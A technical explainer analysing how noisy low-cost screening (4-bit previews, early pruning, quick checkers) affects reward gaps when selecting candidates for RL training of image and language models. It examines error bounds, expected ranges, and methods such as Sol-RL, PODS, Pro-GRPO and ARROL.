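The number of wrong verdicts is more useful here than their size. Suppose a pool has 8 correct and 8 incorrect answers, and the checker accepts all the correct ones plus one incorrect one. Training then randomly keeps 4 of the 9 accepted answers and 4 of the 7 rejected ones. The kept accepted answers have an expected full score of 8/9, or about 0.89, and the kept rejected ones have a score of 0, so the single error reduces the expected gap from 1 to 0.89.

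### How Li and colleagues derive Δ

All of these bounds need a value for Δ. Li and colleagues derive one from two standard tools, Lipschitz constants and Grönwall's inequality.

A *Lipschitz constant* limits how steep a function can be. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

where the double bars mean the size of a number or a list of numbers. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The function x² has none that works for all numbers, because it keeps getting steeper.

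Sol-RL's sampler moves an image x from noise to a finished picture along a path. At time t, the model outputs a velocity v(x, t), which determines how the image changes next. Li and colleagues treat 4-bit arithmetic as a small extra push e(t) on that velocity:

16-bit path: dx/dt = v(x, t)

4-bit path: dx̃/dt = v(x̃, t) + e(t)

Both paths start from the same seed, so the distance between them, D(t), begins at zero. It can grow for two reasons. Rounding adds new error, and the model may respond differently to the two images because they are no longer the same. If the velocity has Lipschitz constant Lᵥ, then

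dD/dt ≤ Lᵥ D + ‖e(t)‖

*Grönwall's inequality* turns this limit on the rate of growth into a limit on the distance itself. It works like compound interest on a debt. An error made at time s grows at a rate of at most Lᵥ until the end of the path at time T, so it can become at most e^(Lᵥ(T − s)) times as large. Adding up the errors made along the whole path, and giving each one the longest possible time to grow, yields

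D(T) ≤ e^(LᵥT) × total rounding error

where the total rounding error is the integral of ‖e(t)‖ over the path. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) uses the same argument without rounding to show that two paths from different starting points separate by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a time T.

The last step converts a difference between images into a difference between scores. If the reward model has Lipschitz constant L_R, then

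Δ = L_R × e^(LᵥT) × total rounding error

This derivation leaves out part of Sol-RL's screening error. Li and colleagues define e(t) as the effect of 4-bit rounding and low-precision solver arithmetic, but Sol-RL also reduces the number of steps from 10 to 6. Taking fewer steps adds an error of its own, and the standard limit on that error contains a similar exponential. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Matters*, give it for Euler's method, the simplest sampler, as

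(C / L) × (e^(LT) − 1) × h

where h is the largest step size and C measures how sharply the path bends.

### Why the exponential makes this Δ useless

The factor e^(LᵥT) grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant Lᵥ. Image models of this kind usually run from time 0 to time 1, so T = 1. A Lipschitz constant of 2.3 then multiplies the rounding error by about 10, and a constant of 6.9 multiplies it by about 1,000.

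The constant for a real model is probably much larger. In *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for the steepest response of a small image model with 9 million parameters. For longer problems, their estimates levelled off at around 400, with a maximum of 580. A constant of 400 would multiply the rounding error by e^400, a number with 174 digits. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Lᵥ, because the search also varied the model's conditioning input, which stays fixed during screening. But even a constant 20 times smaller would multiply the rounding error by nearly 500 million.

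Using separate steps instead of a continuous path lowers the limit, but not by enough. With n equal Euler steps, an error can grow by a factor of at most (1 + L/n)ⁿ. For 6 steps and L = 400, this factor is about 100 billion.

*Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (Kunkel, 2025) gives an example in which the error does grow exponentially, so the exponential isn't simply a flaw in the proof. The velocity is λx, with λ > 0, and the perturbed velocity is λx + ε. After one unit of time, the two paths are (ε/λ)(e^λ − 1) apart.

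The Lipschitz constant is the same whether paths move together or apart. A velocity of −λx is as steep as one of λx, but it pulls paths towards each other, so errors shrink. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.01.

| Lipschitz constant | Limit from e^L | Actual error, paths spreading | Actual error, paths converging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.29 | 0.0020 |
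| 10 | 220 | 22 | 0.0010 |

When paths converge, a larger Lipschitz constant makes the true error smaller but the limit on that error much larger. A *one-sided Lipschitz constant* can distinguish converging paths from separating ones, because it measures only how fast paths separate. *FLINT* (2026), a paper on reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, notes that this constant can be negative. Using it would give a better limit, but it can't be negative everywhere in a useful image generator, because a model that turns two similar seeds into very different pictures has to spread their paths apart somewhere.

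Real rounding errors are also unlikely to point in the worst direction at every step. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (Zhong, Yan and Zhang, 2025) found that each step of a model trained on small images could enlarge an error in the most sensitive direction, and concluded that errors tend to accumulate exponentially. But this measurement gives the largest possible growth at each step, so errors in other directions may grow less or shrink. Sol-RL's high rank correlations would be hard to explain if its errors grew at anywhere near the maximum rate.

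Even if the exponential were tolerable, it would be hard to find a Lipschitz constant that is certain to be large enough. Zhan and colleagues, who worked with FLUX.1-dev, one of the models in the Sol-RL experiments, describe an exact calculation as infeasible. They estimated the steepness at points along the paths and took the 95th percentile. This was enough to compare prompts, and they found that more detailed prompts gave lower estimates and more accurate reconstructions. But a guarantee needs the maximum, including at images that nobody tested. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that their estimates are not certified upper bounds.

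A certified bound does exist for simple networks. *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) obtains one by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the network's layers. Fifty layers that each stretch their input by at most a factor of 1.5 would give a bound of more than 600 million, and that number would go into the exponent.

Other theoretical work has the same problem. *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) calls the exponential dependence undesirable because a learned velocity may have a large Lipschitz constant. *Learning Clean Generative Processes from Noisy Measurements* (2026) has a factor that is exponential in the number of pixels for one type of model, and describes such estimates as "qualitative for images". *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (Cont, 2026) notes that the ideal velocity may not be Lipschitz at all, because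 it depends on how sharply the probability density of images changes.

Kunkel notes that samplers that add fresh randomness at each step can avoid the exponential factor, but that result compares the overall distributions of two sets of images. Screening works only if the rough and finished images from the same seed have similar scores, and two samplers could produce identical distributions while giving each seed a completely different picture.

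The formula still shows what drives the error. With everything else fixed, halving the total rounding error halves the limit. The formula also shows that Δ depends on the model as well as the number format, since training changes the velocity and can change Lᵥ with it. Li and colleagues, however, call Δ a "static constant" set by the format and the integration steps.

The 4Δ bound still holds for any valid Δ. An engineer can use a measured value instead, but the guarantee then covers only the prompts whose errors stay within that value.

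## Estimating the reward gap to expect

The 4Δ bound limits how much of the gap screening can remove from any one pool, but it doesn't give the gap to expect from a typical pool. Li and colleagues turn it into a statement about averages:

E[Ŵ] ≥ 2σ√(2 log N) − 4Δ

E[Ŵ] is the retained gap averaged over many pools, σ is the standard deviation of the full scores for one prompt, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term represents the full gap, which grows with N, but it overestimates that gap at every pool size. A measured Δ also usually grows with the pool. Li and colleagues instead treat Δ as a constant, which leads them to conclude that a large enough pool will "inevitably overpower" the screening noise.

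### How large the full gap is

Li and colleagues model the full scores for a prompt as draws from a normal distribution. The highest of N such scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where

m = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x. The integral covers every case where one candidate scores x and the other N − 1 score less. By symmetry, the lowest score is on average m standard deviations below the mean, so the average full gap is 2mσ. The integral has no simple solution, but *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a few lines of Python that evaluate it, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m for every N up to 200.

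| Pool size, N | 2√(2 log N) | Exact average gap, in units of σ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.04 | 3.90 | 29% |
| 48 | 5.57 | 4.47 | 25% |
| 72 | 5.85 | 4.78 | 22% |
| 96 | 6.04 | 4.99 | 21% |

The square-root formula is always too high because it is an upper limit on the average. To see why, let M be the highest of N standard normal scores. For any positive number t,

e^(t E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N e^(t²/2)

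The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the mean of e^(tx) is e^(t²/2) for a standard normal x. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (log N)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 log N), which gives E[M] ≤ √(2 log N).

Putting an upper limit on the full gap into a lower bound on the retained gap makes that bound false. With perfect screening, Δ is 0 and the retained gap equals the full gap. For N = 96 the formula then promises at least 6.04σ, but the average pool has only 4.99σ to offer. The corrected bound for normal scores is

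E[Ŵ] ≥ 2mσ − 4Δ

*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves lower bounds on the average maximum that hold for finite N, for readers who need a formula instead of a table.

The square-root formula approaches the exact value as N grows, but very slowly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, show that it is 8% too high even for a million draws, and recommend against using it unless N is "fantastically large". Rick Wicklin writes in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* that he has seen researchers use large-sample formulas like this for samples as small as 50 or 100. DasGupta and colleagues offer a better approximation, m ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.561/N), which gives a gap of 5.04σ for N = 96, about 1% too high.

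The original formula is more accurate for estimating the benefit of enlarging the pool. It predicts that going from 24 candidates to 96 adds 1.00σ, and the actual increase is 1.09σ.

### Rewards with a ceiling

Li and colleagues also call the distribution of scores "sub-Gaussian", which is a much weaker assumption than normality. It means the tails shrink at least as fast as a normal distribution's, which limits how far the scores can spread but doesn't require them to spread at all. A reward model that gave every image the same score would meet the condition, and its gap would always be zero.

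Any score with a fixed minimum and maximum is also sub-Gaussian once its mean is subtracted, as *Sub-Gaussian random variables* explains. The gap can't exceed the distance between those limits, so it levels off as N grows. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 0.92 for 24 candidates and 0.98 for 96. The standard deviation is 0.289, so the square-root formula predicts a gap of 1.74 for 96 candidates, although the largest possible gap is 1. If Δ is 0.25 or more on this scale, the 4Δ bound doesn't guarantee a positive gap, however large the pool is.

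At least one of the rewards that Li and colleagues use has such a ceiling. CLIPScore is a cosine similarity, so it can't exceed 1. The ceiling may matter little in a pool of 96 candidates if their scores stay far below it. σ probably matters more, because the full gap is proportional to it. If training makes the candidates for a prompt more alike, the gap shrinks even though N stays the same.

### The average loss from screening

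The corrected bound still assumes the worst about every error. Estimating the average loss requires an assumption about how the errors behave, and the simplest is that full scores and screening scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. This is the correlation between the scores themselves, not between their ranks. Each full score then splits into two parts:

R = μ + ρσZ + e

Z is the candidate's screening score, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and μ is the mean full score. The remainder e is independent of Z and has mean zero.

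The screen picks the candidate with the highest Z, which averages m. Because the choice doesn't depend on e, the remainder still averages zero for the picked candidate. The picked best therefore has an average full score of μ + ρmσ, and the picked worst has one of μ − ρmσ. Subtracting gives

E[Ŵ] = ρ × 2mσ = ρ × E[W*]

So, on average, the share of the full gap that remains equals the correlation. Statisticians call the full score of the candidate at a given screening rank a *concomitant*. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, states the rule for any rank and credits it to David and Galambos.

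Li and colleagues report rank correlations, but for jointly normal scores there are formulas that convert these to ρ. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the relationships, which rearrange to

ρ ≈ 2 sin(π × Spearman / 6)

ρ = sin(π × Kendall / 2)

The average Spearman value of 0.927 gives a ρ of about 0.93, so about 4.65σ of the original 4.99σ gap should remain in a pool of 96. The average Kendall value of 0.798 gives a ρ of 0.95, or a gap of 4.74σ. The two estimates would be closer if the scores were exactly normal, but the difference is small. The Spearman values for individual reward models give expected gaps from 4.53σ for CLIPScore to 4.73σ for HPSv2.

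The correlation must be measured among candidates for the same prompt. Some prompts produce candidates that score high in both their rough and finished versions, so pooling candidates from many prompts can give a high correlation even if the screen can't distinguish between the candidates for any one prompt.

### Why the guarantee is so much lower

The same correlation also gives the size of a typical screening error. If the errors are independent of the full scores and have standard deviation s, then

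ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²)

as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) sets out for noisy estimates of a product change's value. A ρ of 0.93 means that s is about 0.39σ.

In a pool of 96, the largest error, ignoring its sign, averages about 2.73s, or 1.05σ. Using this as Δ makes the worst-case loss 4.2σ, which leaves a guaranteed gap of only about 0.8σ.

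| Average for a pool of 96 | Gap, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| Observed gap, W̃ | 5.3 |
| Full gap, W* | 5.0 |
| Expected retained gap, ρ × W* | 4.7 |
| Guaranteed by W̃ − 2Δ | 3.2 |
| Guaranteed by W* − 4Δ | 0.8 |

The guarantee is so far below the expected gap because it allows for the largest errors to fall on the wrong candidates. Random errors rarely fall this way, and the average loss at each end is only about 0.17σ. The guarantee based on the observed gap is much higher because it allows for two such errors instead of four.

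The observed gap is larger than the full gap because noise spreads the scores out. An engineer can correct for this by fitting a straight line that predicts full scores from screening scores on test prompts. The expected retained gap for a new prompt is then

slope × W̃

With independent noise, the slope is ρ², or about 0.87 here, so the observed gap of 5.3σ corresponds to an estimated true gap of 4.65σ. This estimate doesn't require normally distributed scores, as long as the straight line fits well across the whole range, including the ends. For a single prompt, the actual gap will typically differ from the estimate by about 0.5σ.

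Δ usually depends on N because the largest error tends to grow with the size of the pool. With the same normal errors, it averages 0.86σ in a pool of 24 and 1.05σ in a pool of 96. Only a limit that covers every possible image, like the one Li and colleagues derive from Lipschitz constants, is the same for every N, and that limit is far too large to use.

For very large pools of normal scores with normal errors, the guaranteed gap is roughly

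2(σ − 2s)√(2 log N)

The guarantee keeps growing with N only if s is less than half of σ, which requires a correlation above 0.89. With a noisier screen, a larger pool eventually weakens the guarantee, even though the expected retained gap keeps increasing. Errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution make Δ grow faster, which matters most for reward-model error.

### The gap between group averages

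The range describes only two candidates, but Sol-RL trains on 24. For its update, the average full score of the top 12 minus that of the bottom 12 is a more useful measure. This *mean gap* needs the expected score at each rank, not only at the ends. A standard approximation, due to Blom, puts the candidate with rank r, counting from the lowest, at

Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8) / (N + 1/4))

standard deviations from the mean. RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, describes it as accurate to two decimal places for nine or more draws. Averaging over the top 12 and bottom 12 ranks gives the last column below.

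| Pool size, N | Range, in units of σ | Mean gap with 12 from each end, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.90 | 1.54 |
| 48 | 4.47 | 2.49 |
| 72 | 4.78 | 2.95 |
| 96 | 4.99 | 3.24 |

Going from 24 candidates to 96 raises the range by only 28% but roughly doubles the mean gap between the top 12 and bottom 12. With 24 candidates, these groups include everything in the pool, even the middle candidates that barely differ from each other, whereas with 96 they are only the top and bottom eighths. In a very large pool, the mean gap would be 1.60σ between the top and bottom halves and 3.29σ between the top and bottom eighths, so the improvement comes almost entirely from keeping a smaller share of the candidates.

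The correlation rule applies to every rank, so it applies to the mean gap too. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) uses the same reasoning to value the top M of N business proposals, and shows that their average true value rises as the noise in the estimates falls. With a ρ of 0.93, screening reduces Sol-RL's expected mean gap from 3.24σ to about 3.02σ. Selecting from 96 candidates adds 1.70σ to the gap compared with training on 24 unselected ones, so screening errors remove about an eighth of the gain. The benefit to the trained model may not be proportional to the gap, but this estimate is consistent with the small differences that Li and colleagues found between screened and full-precision selection on two of their three models.

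### When some candidates are noisier than others

So far we have assumed that every candidate's score is equally noisy. In practice, scores may be less reliable for rough versions of cluttered images than of simple ones, even for the same prompt. A predictor that scores half-finished answers will probably be less accurate for those with more left to write. Candidates with noisier scores then fill the top and bottom of the ranking because their scores spread further in both directions.

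Suppose the full scores of 96 candidates come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The screening scores are exact for 90 candidates and have errors with a standard deviation of 3σ for the other six. The highest of the 90 exact scores averages 2.47σ above the mean. The six noisy scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9)σ, or 3.16σ, so the highest of them averages 4.0σ above the mean.

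About three times in four, the screen picks one of the six noisy candidates as the best. On average, only a tenth of a noisy candidate's apparent lead over the mean is real, so these picks have an average full score only 0.5σ above the mean. Removing all six before ranking would raise the average to 2.47σ. At the bottom, a noisy candidate likewise often takes the place of one with a truly low score.

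*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can get much worse. For any distribution of non-negative rewards, the paper constructs a pool with a few very noisy candidates in which picking the highest score earns at most four times the average reward. A better rule earns at least half of the expected maximum, which can be far more than four times the average. Subtracting a fixed multiple of each candidate's noise level can fail just as badly, because a penalty large enough to keep very noisy candidates from the top can also reject good candidates that are only slightly noisy.

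Their alternative is to pick a fraction at random, keep that share of the pool with the least noise, and choose the highest-scoring candidate from it. This requires only a ranking of the candidates by noise level. But if half the candidates have low noise, the guaranteed value is only 1/80 of the expected maximum, so the result is more useful for showing which rules can fail than for estimating the gap.

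An engineer who can estimate the noise levels can do better by moving each screening score towards the prompt's mean:

Expected full score = μ + (R̃ᵢ − μ) × σ² / (σ² + sᵢ²)

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the error for candidate i. An exact score stays where it is, and a score with an error of 3σ keeps only a tenth of its distance from the mean. With normal scores and errors, picking the highest adjusted score gives the best expected result at the top, and picking the lowest does the same at the bottom.

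Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty keeps doubtful candidates out of the top group but pushes them into the bottom one, so a method that trains on both groups would have to add the penalty when choosing the worst. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtracted such a penalty when picking only the best answer. They estimated uncertainty from how poorly a small network predicted the reward model's internal features. With 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 71.5% with the reward model alone to 81.1% with the penalty. The scoring errors in their test came from the reward model rather than from a rough screen, but the result suggests that even an imperfect estimate of each candidate's uncertainty can improve selection.

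Even equal noise can reverse a ranking if its distribution is unusual. In an example from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, each reward is either −1 or +1 and each error is either −10 or +10. A score of 9 is then possible only if the reward is −1, and a score of −9 only if it is +1. They prove that when errors are normally distributed and of equal size, a higher score always means a higher expected reward.

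### When a checker passes wrong answers

In tasks with pass/fail rewards, the expected gap depends on how often the model succeeds and how often the checker is wrong. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are correct, and a quick checker passes 5% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the correct ones. For every 10,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
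| Correct answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 answers that pass are correct, or about 27%. Even a low false-pass rate produces many false passes here, because there are 49 times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Only 0.2% of the answers that fail are correct. The expected true reward gap between a randomly chosen pass and a randomly chosen fail is therefore about 0.27, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

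Multiplying the slope of the fitted line, 0.27, by the observed gap of 1 correctly gives a true gap of 0.27. The ρ rule doesn't apply here because pass/fail scores are far from normally distributed. It would predict that nearly half of the gap remains, since the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth is 0.48.

The same checker is much more useful when the model succeeds more often.

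| Share of answers that are correct | Share of passes that are real | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.85 |

A larger pool doesn't make a pass more trustworthy, because the checker doesn't rank the answers it passes. With 96 answers and a 2% success rate, a pool has on average 6.4 passes, of which 1.7 are correct answers. About 14% of pools contain no correct answer, and nearly all of those contain at least one false pass, so training on them would reward only wrong answers.

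For prompts this hard, reducing false passes helps far more than reducing false fails. Cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of passes that are real from 27% to 65%, while eliminating false fails would raise it only to 29%.

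## Choosing the pool size, the number kept and the selection rule

Even when engineers know how noisy a screen is, they still have to choose the pool size N, the number of candidates to keep K, and the selection rule. The best N and K depend mainly on how long generating a candidate takes compared with training on one, so settings that suit short mathematics answers may be wrong for images.

### Which candidates to keep

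PODS, the maximum-variance rule from Xu and colleagues, always keeps candidates from the top and bottom of the ranking, so a program needs to check only 25 of the more than 10²² ways to choose 24 candidates from 96.

The proof swaps one candidate at a time. Suppose a set with mean μ includes a reward x that is at or below μ, but leaves out a lower reward, x − d. Swapping the two changes the variance by

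(d / K) × [2(μ − x) + d(1 − 1/K)]

Neither term in the brackets can be negative, so the swap never reduces the variance. Replacing a kept candidate above the mean with one that has a higher reward never reduces it either. Repeating these swaps eventually leaves the kept candidates in one block at the top of the ranking and one at the bottom.

The program sorts the rewards and tries every way of dividing K between the two ends. Running totals of the rewards and their squares make each variance quick to calculate, so sorting takes most of the time, and the total time is proportional to N log N.

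The division between highest and lowest rewards that gives the most variance can be uneven. Suppose a pool has rewards of 0, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8, and K = 4. Keeping two from each end gives 0, 6, 8 and 8, with a variance of 10.75. Keeping the lowest one and the highest three gives 0, 8, 8 and 8, with a variance of 12. Under the even division, the candidate with a reward of 6 is kept as one of the worst, but its reward is above the kept set's mean of 5.5, so GRPO would give it a positive advantage. If rewards are only 0 or 1, an even division is best whenever the pool has enough of each, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of kept answers that are correct.

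Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and compared their maximum-variance rule with keeping the highest rewards, choosing at random, and taking candidates at evenly spaced ranks. Maximum variance gave the best accuracy throughout training. Random selection produces, on average, the same update as generating only K candidates, so it wastes the rest of the pool. Selecting evenly spaced ranks keeps uninformative candidates from the middle of the ranking.

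There is similar evidence for images. *Expand and Prune* got better results by training on the 12 images that had the greatest variance than by training on all 24 images for a prompt.

### How many to generate and keep

In the same GSM8K setting, Xu and colleagues found that a pool of about 64 answers gave the best accuracy for a given training time, and that results got worse beyond 128. Larger pools filled the single GPU's memory and slowed generation, while each extra answer added less variety. The number kept, K, mattered less, and accuracy held up until K fell to about 4. They recommend a pool two to four times as large as the kept set, or up to 16 times if memory is tight.

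Across six combinations of model, task and hardware, PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster than GRPO. The 3.0 figure is the least reliable, because PODS is listed as training on 16 answers per prompt and GRPO on only 8. In the two settings with eight GPUs, both methods generated 512 answers per prompt, and PODS was 1.7 times faster because it trained on only 128 of them.

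A pool of 64 was best for that model and GPU. Li and colleagues' timings for FLUX.1 give a rough idea of how the best size changes when screening makes candidates quicker to evaluate. A finished image takes about 1.9 seconds, a 4-bit screening image about 0.34 seconds, and the rest of an iteration 90 seconds. The table shows the expected mean gap between the top 12 and bottom 12 divided by the time per iteration, assuming normal scores and a correlation of 0.93 between screening and full scores.

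| Pool size, N | Gap per 100 seconds, all images finished | Gap per 100 seconds, 4-bit screening |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.13σ | 1.13σ (no screening needed) |
| 48 | 1.37σ | 1.52σ |
| 72 | 1.29σ | 1.71σ |
| 96 | 1.18σ | 1.78σ |
| 144 | 0.99σ | 1.82σ |
| 192 | 0.85σ | 1.79σ |

Without screening, the best pool size in the table is 48. With screening it is 144, but any size from 96 to 192 gives a result within 3% of the best. These figures were calculated as if the benefit to the model were proportional to the gap. The timings for finished images may also come from uncompiled code, which would exaggerate the advantage of screening.

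In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues had no quick screen, so they finished every Stable Diffusion 1.4 image in pools of 16, 64 and 256 before selecting the top 8 and bottom 8. Training converged faster with larger pools. If the scores were normally distributed, the mean gap between the two groups would be 1.5σ, 3.2σ and 4.4σ, so the second fourfold increase in pool size adds less than the first. The largest pool also requires 16 finished images for every one used in training, and they left the scheme optional.

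Adding Sol-RL's screen to DanceGRPO would require saving the noise from every sampling step, as well as the seed, so that promising images could be regenerated at higher quality. DanceGRPO gives all the images for a prompt the same starting noise, so they differ only because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step.

### Dropping images before they are finished

Pro-GRPO, the method in *Expand and Prune*, avoids regeneration by starting every image at full quality and stopping the less useful ones early. At a checkpoint, the program has a partly formed image x and the model's estimate v of how x should change. It takes one large step to the end instead of the remaining small ones:

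preview = x + (T − t) × v

where t is the current time and T is the end of the path. The reward model scores the preview, and that score serves as R̃. The maximum-variance rule then determines which images continue.

In the main experiment, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 48 images go through the first 5 of 10 steps, 24 continue to step 7, and 12 reach the end. Only those 12 receive a full score and enter the update. This takes 324 image steps per prompt (48 × 5 + 24 × 2 + 12 × 3), compared with 480 for finishing all 48. Decoding and scoring the 72 previews takes about as much computation as another 53 image steps.

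The baseline, Flow-GRPO, finishes 24 images in only 240 steps and trains on all of them. Pro-GRPO therefore uses more computation during generation but saves time by training on half as many images.

| Method | Images at each stage | PickScore after training | Stated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 24 | 23.322 | 1.00 |
| Pro-GRPO, light version | 24 → 16 → 12 | 23.722 | 1.41 |
| Pro-GRPO, standard | 48 → 24 → 12 | 24.008 | 1.26 |

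The paper's operation counts imply larger speedups of 1.70 and 1.35. On GenEval, which was not part of the training reward, the standard version scored only slightly higher than Flow-GRPO (0.726 versus 0.719).

Cutting later gave better results in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, where the program cut 32 images to 8 over two checkpoints. The final HPSv2.1 score was 0.373 with checkpoints at steps 10 and 20, 0.382 at steps 20 and 30, and 0.391 at steps 30 and 40. DanceGRPO scored 0.369 by training on 16 unselected images, so the earliest cuts lost most of the benefit. The paper elsewhere gives 0.386 instead of 0.391 for what appears to be the same run, but this doesn't change the order.

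Early previews are less accurate partly because the model has had fewer steps to determine the image's content. The sampler also adds random noise after each checkpoint, so even an excellent preview can't predict the final score exactly.

The 4Δ bound applies at each checkpoint, so the losses can add up. If the largest errors at the two checkpoints are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the range of full scores among the survivors is at most 4(Δ₁ + Δ₂) smaller than in the original pool.

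### Predicting which answers will be correct

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PODS, stop unpromising mathematics answers early with a method called ARROL in *Prune as You Generate*. Answers can run to 8,192 tokens. After the first 512, a small network uses the language model's internal state to score the answer so far. The program compares this score with those of earlier answers whose outcomes are known, and converts it into an estimated probability of success, q, which serves as the screening score. The full score is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

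They also considered using the model's confidence in its own tokens, which requires no extra network. But confidence was often low where an answer usefully reconsidered its earlier steps, and high in passages full of formulas even when the reasoning was wrong.

ARROL aims for a kept set in which half the answers are correct, since that maximises the variance. A theorem in the paper covers the simpler case of removing one answer from a group of N. Suppose every estimate q is within ε of the true probability of success, and the program removes the answer that brings the average estimate for the rest closest to the target. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

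distance from target ≤ smallest achievable distance + 2ε + √(log(2/α) / (2(N − 1)))

The left side is the distance between the actual share of correct answers and the target share. The "smallest achievable distance" is the average distance the best removal would give if the true probabilities were known.

The 2ε term arises the same way as the 2Δ lost at each end of a ranking. The last term allows for chance, because an answer with a 70% probability of success still fails 30% of the time. With groups of 16, as in the experiments, this term is 0.35 at 95% confidence. So even with perfect estimates and a target of one half, the theorem allows anything from 15% to 85% of the remaining answers to be correct.

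The theorem doesn't cover what ARROL actually does, which is to drop about half of the answers at random, using a survival probability for each:

survival probability = 0.5 + c + 0.5 × (0.5 − q)

The constant c keeps the average survival rate at one half, and upper and lower limits give every answer some chance of surviving. As printed, the formula always gives a higher chance of surviving to answers that are likely to be wrong. That improves the balance if most answers are correct, but makes it worse if most are wrong. In the reported runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, 32% of answers were correct with random pruning and 40% with ARROL. That increase is hard to reconcile with the printed formula, so the code may work differently.

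Across four models, ARROL raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 to 2.9 points and made training 1.6 to 1.7 times faster. On the smallest Qwen model, generation time fell from 107 to 73 seconds and update time from 63 to 30. Generation sped up less because every answer has to reach 512 tokens before the program can drop it.

Dropping any half of the answers would give much of this speedup, so the comparison with random pruning is the best test of the predictor. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ARROL was 0.7 to 2.2 points more accurate than random pruning on three benchmarks.

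Xu, Chen and colleagues also report that the network predicts success with about 80% accuracy, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were correct. In their randomly pruned runs on a small Llama model, only 14% of answers were correct, so always predicting failure would have been 86% accurate. Accuracy also does not give a value for ε, the largest error in any estimated probability.

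### What early pruning loses for good

Sol-RL can still generate the finished image from a rejected seed, as long as the model's weights haven't changed. If a program stops an image or answer partway and discards its state, that candidate's full score can't be measured later. Rescoring the candidates that were kept can correct their rewards, but it can't recover a better one that was discarded.

Some answers begin badly and then recover when the model notices its mistake. If a predictor tends to reject these answers, the model will get little practice at recovering, and the bias won't be visible in the finished answers.

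As with Sol-RL's rejected seeds, the program can reveal such bias by finishing a small random sample of rejected candidates and keeping them out of the update. The predictor can also train on these candidates, which its earlier choices would otherwise have removed from its training data.

### Choosing preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on two outputs per prompt, making the one labelled "chosen" more likely relative to the one labelled "rejected". A common recipe generates five outputs and uses the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, which is best-and-worst selection with K = 2.

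A larger pool widens the gap between the best and worst outputs, but it can make the trained model worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with those of a reference model. The win rate, corrected for answer length, was 45.2% with pools of 5, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

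The problem was the rejected output. Only the rejected output changes in the next table; the chosen one is always the highest-scoring of 400. The gaps assume normally distributed scores, for which the highest of 400 averages about 3σ above the mean.

| Rejected output | Approximate gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 6σ | 42.0% |
| Closest to μ − 2σ | 5σ | 49.1% |
| Closest to μ − σ | 4σ | 48.3% |
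| Closest to μ | 3σ | 48.2% |
| Closest to μ + σ | 2σ | 42.3% |
| Closest to μ + 2σ | 1σ | 28.4% |

Training on pairs with small reward gaps works badly, as expected, but the largest gap also gives results about seven points worse than the second largest. Xiao and colleagues argue that very large reward gaps saturate DPO's loss, so the model has little left to learn. However, the reward model's scores don't appear in that loss, which depends on the probabilities that the language model assigns to the two outputs. Another possible explanation is that the lowest-scoring of 400 outputs is often garbled or cut short, and the model can learn to avoid such failures without learning much about quality. That would fit their finding that the pairs with the largest gap gave the lowest training loss but not the best model.

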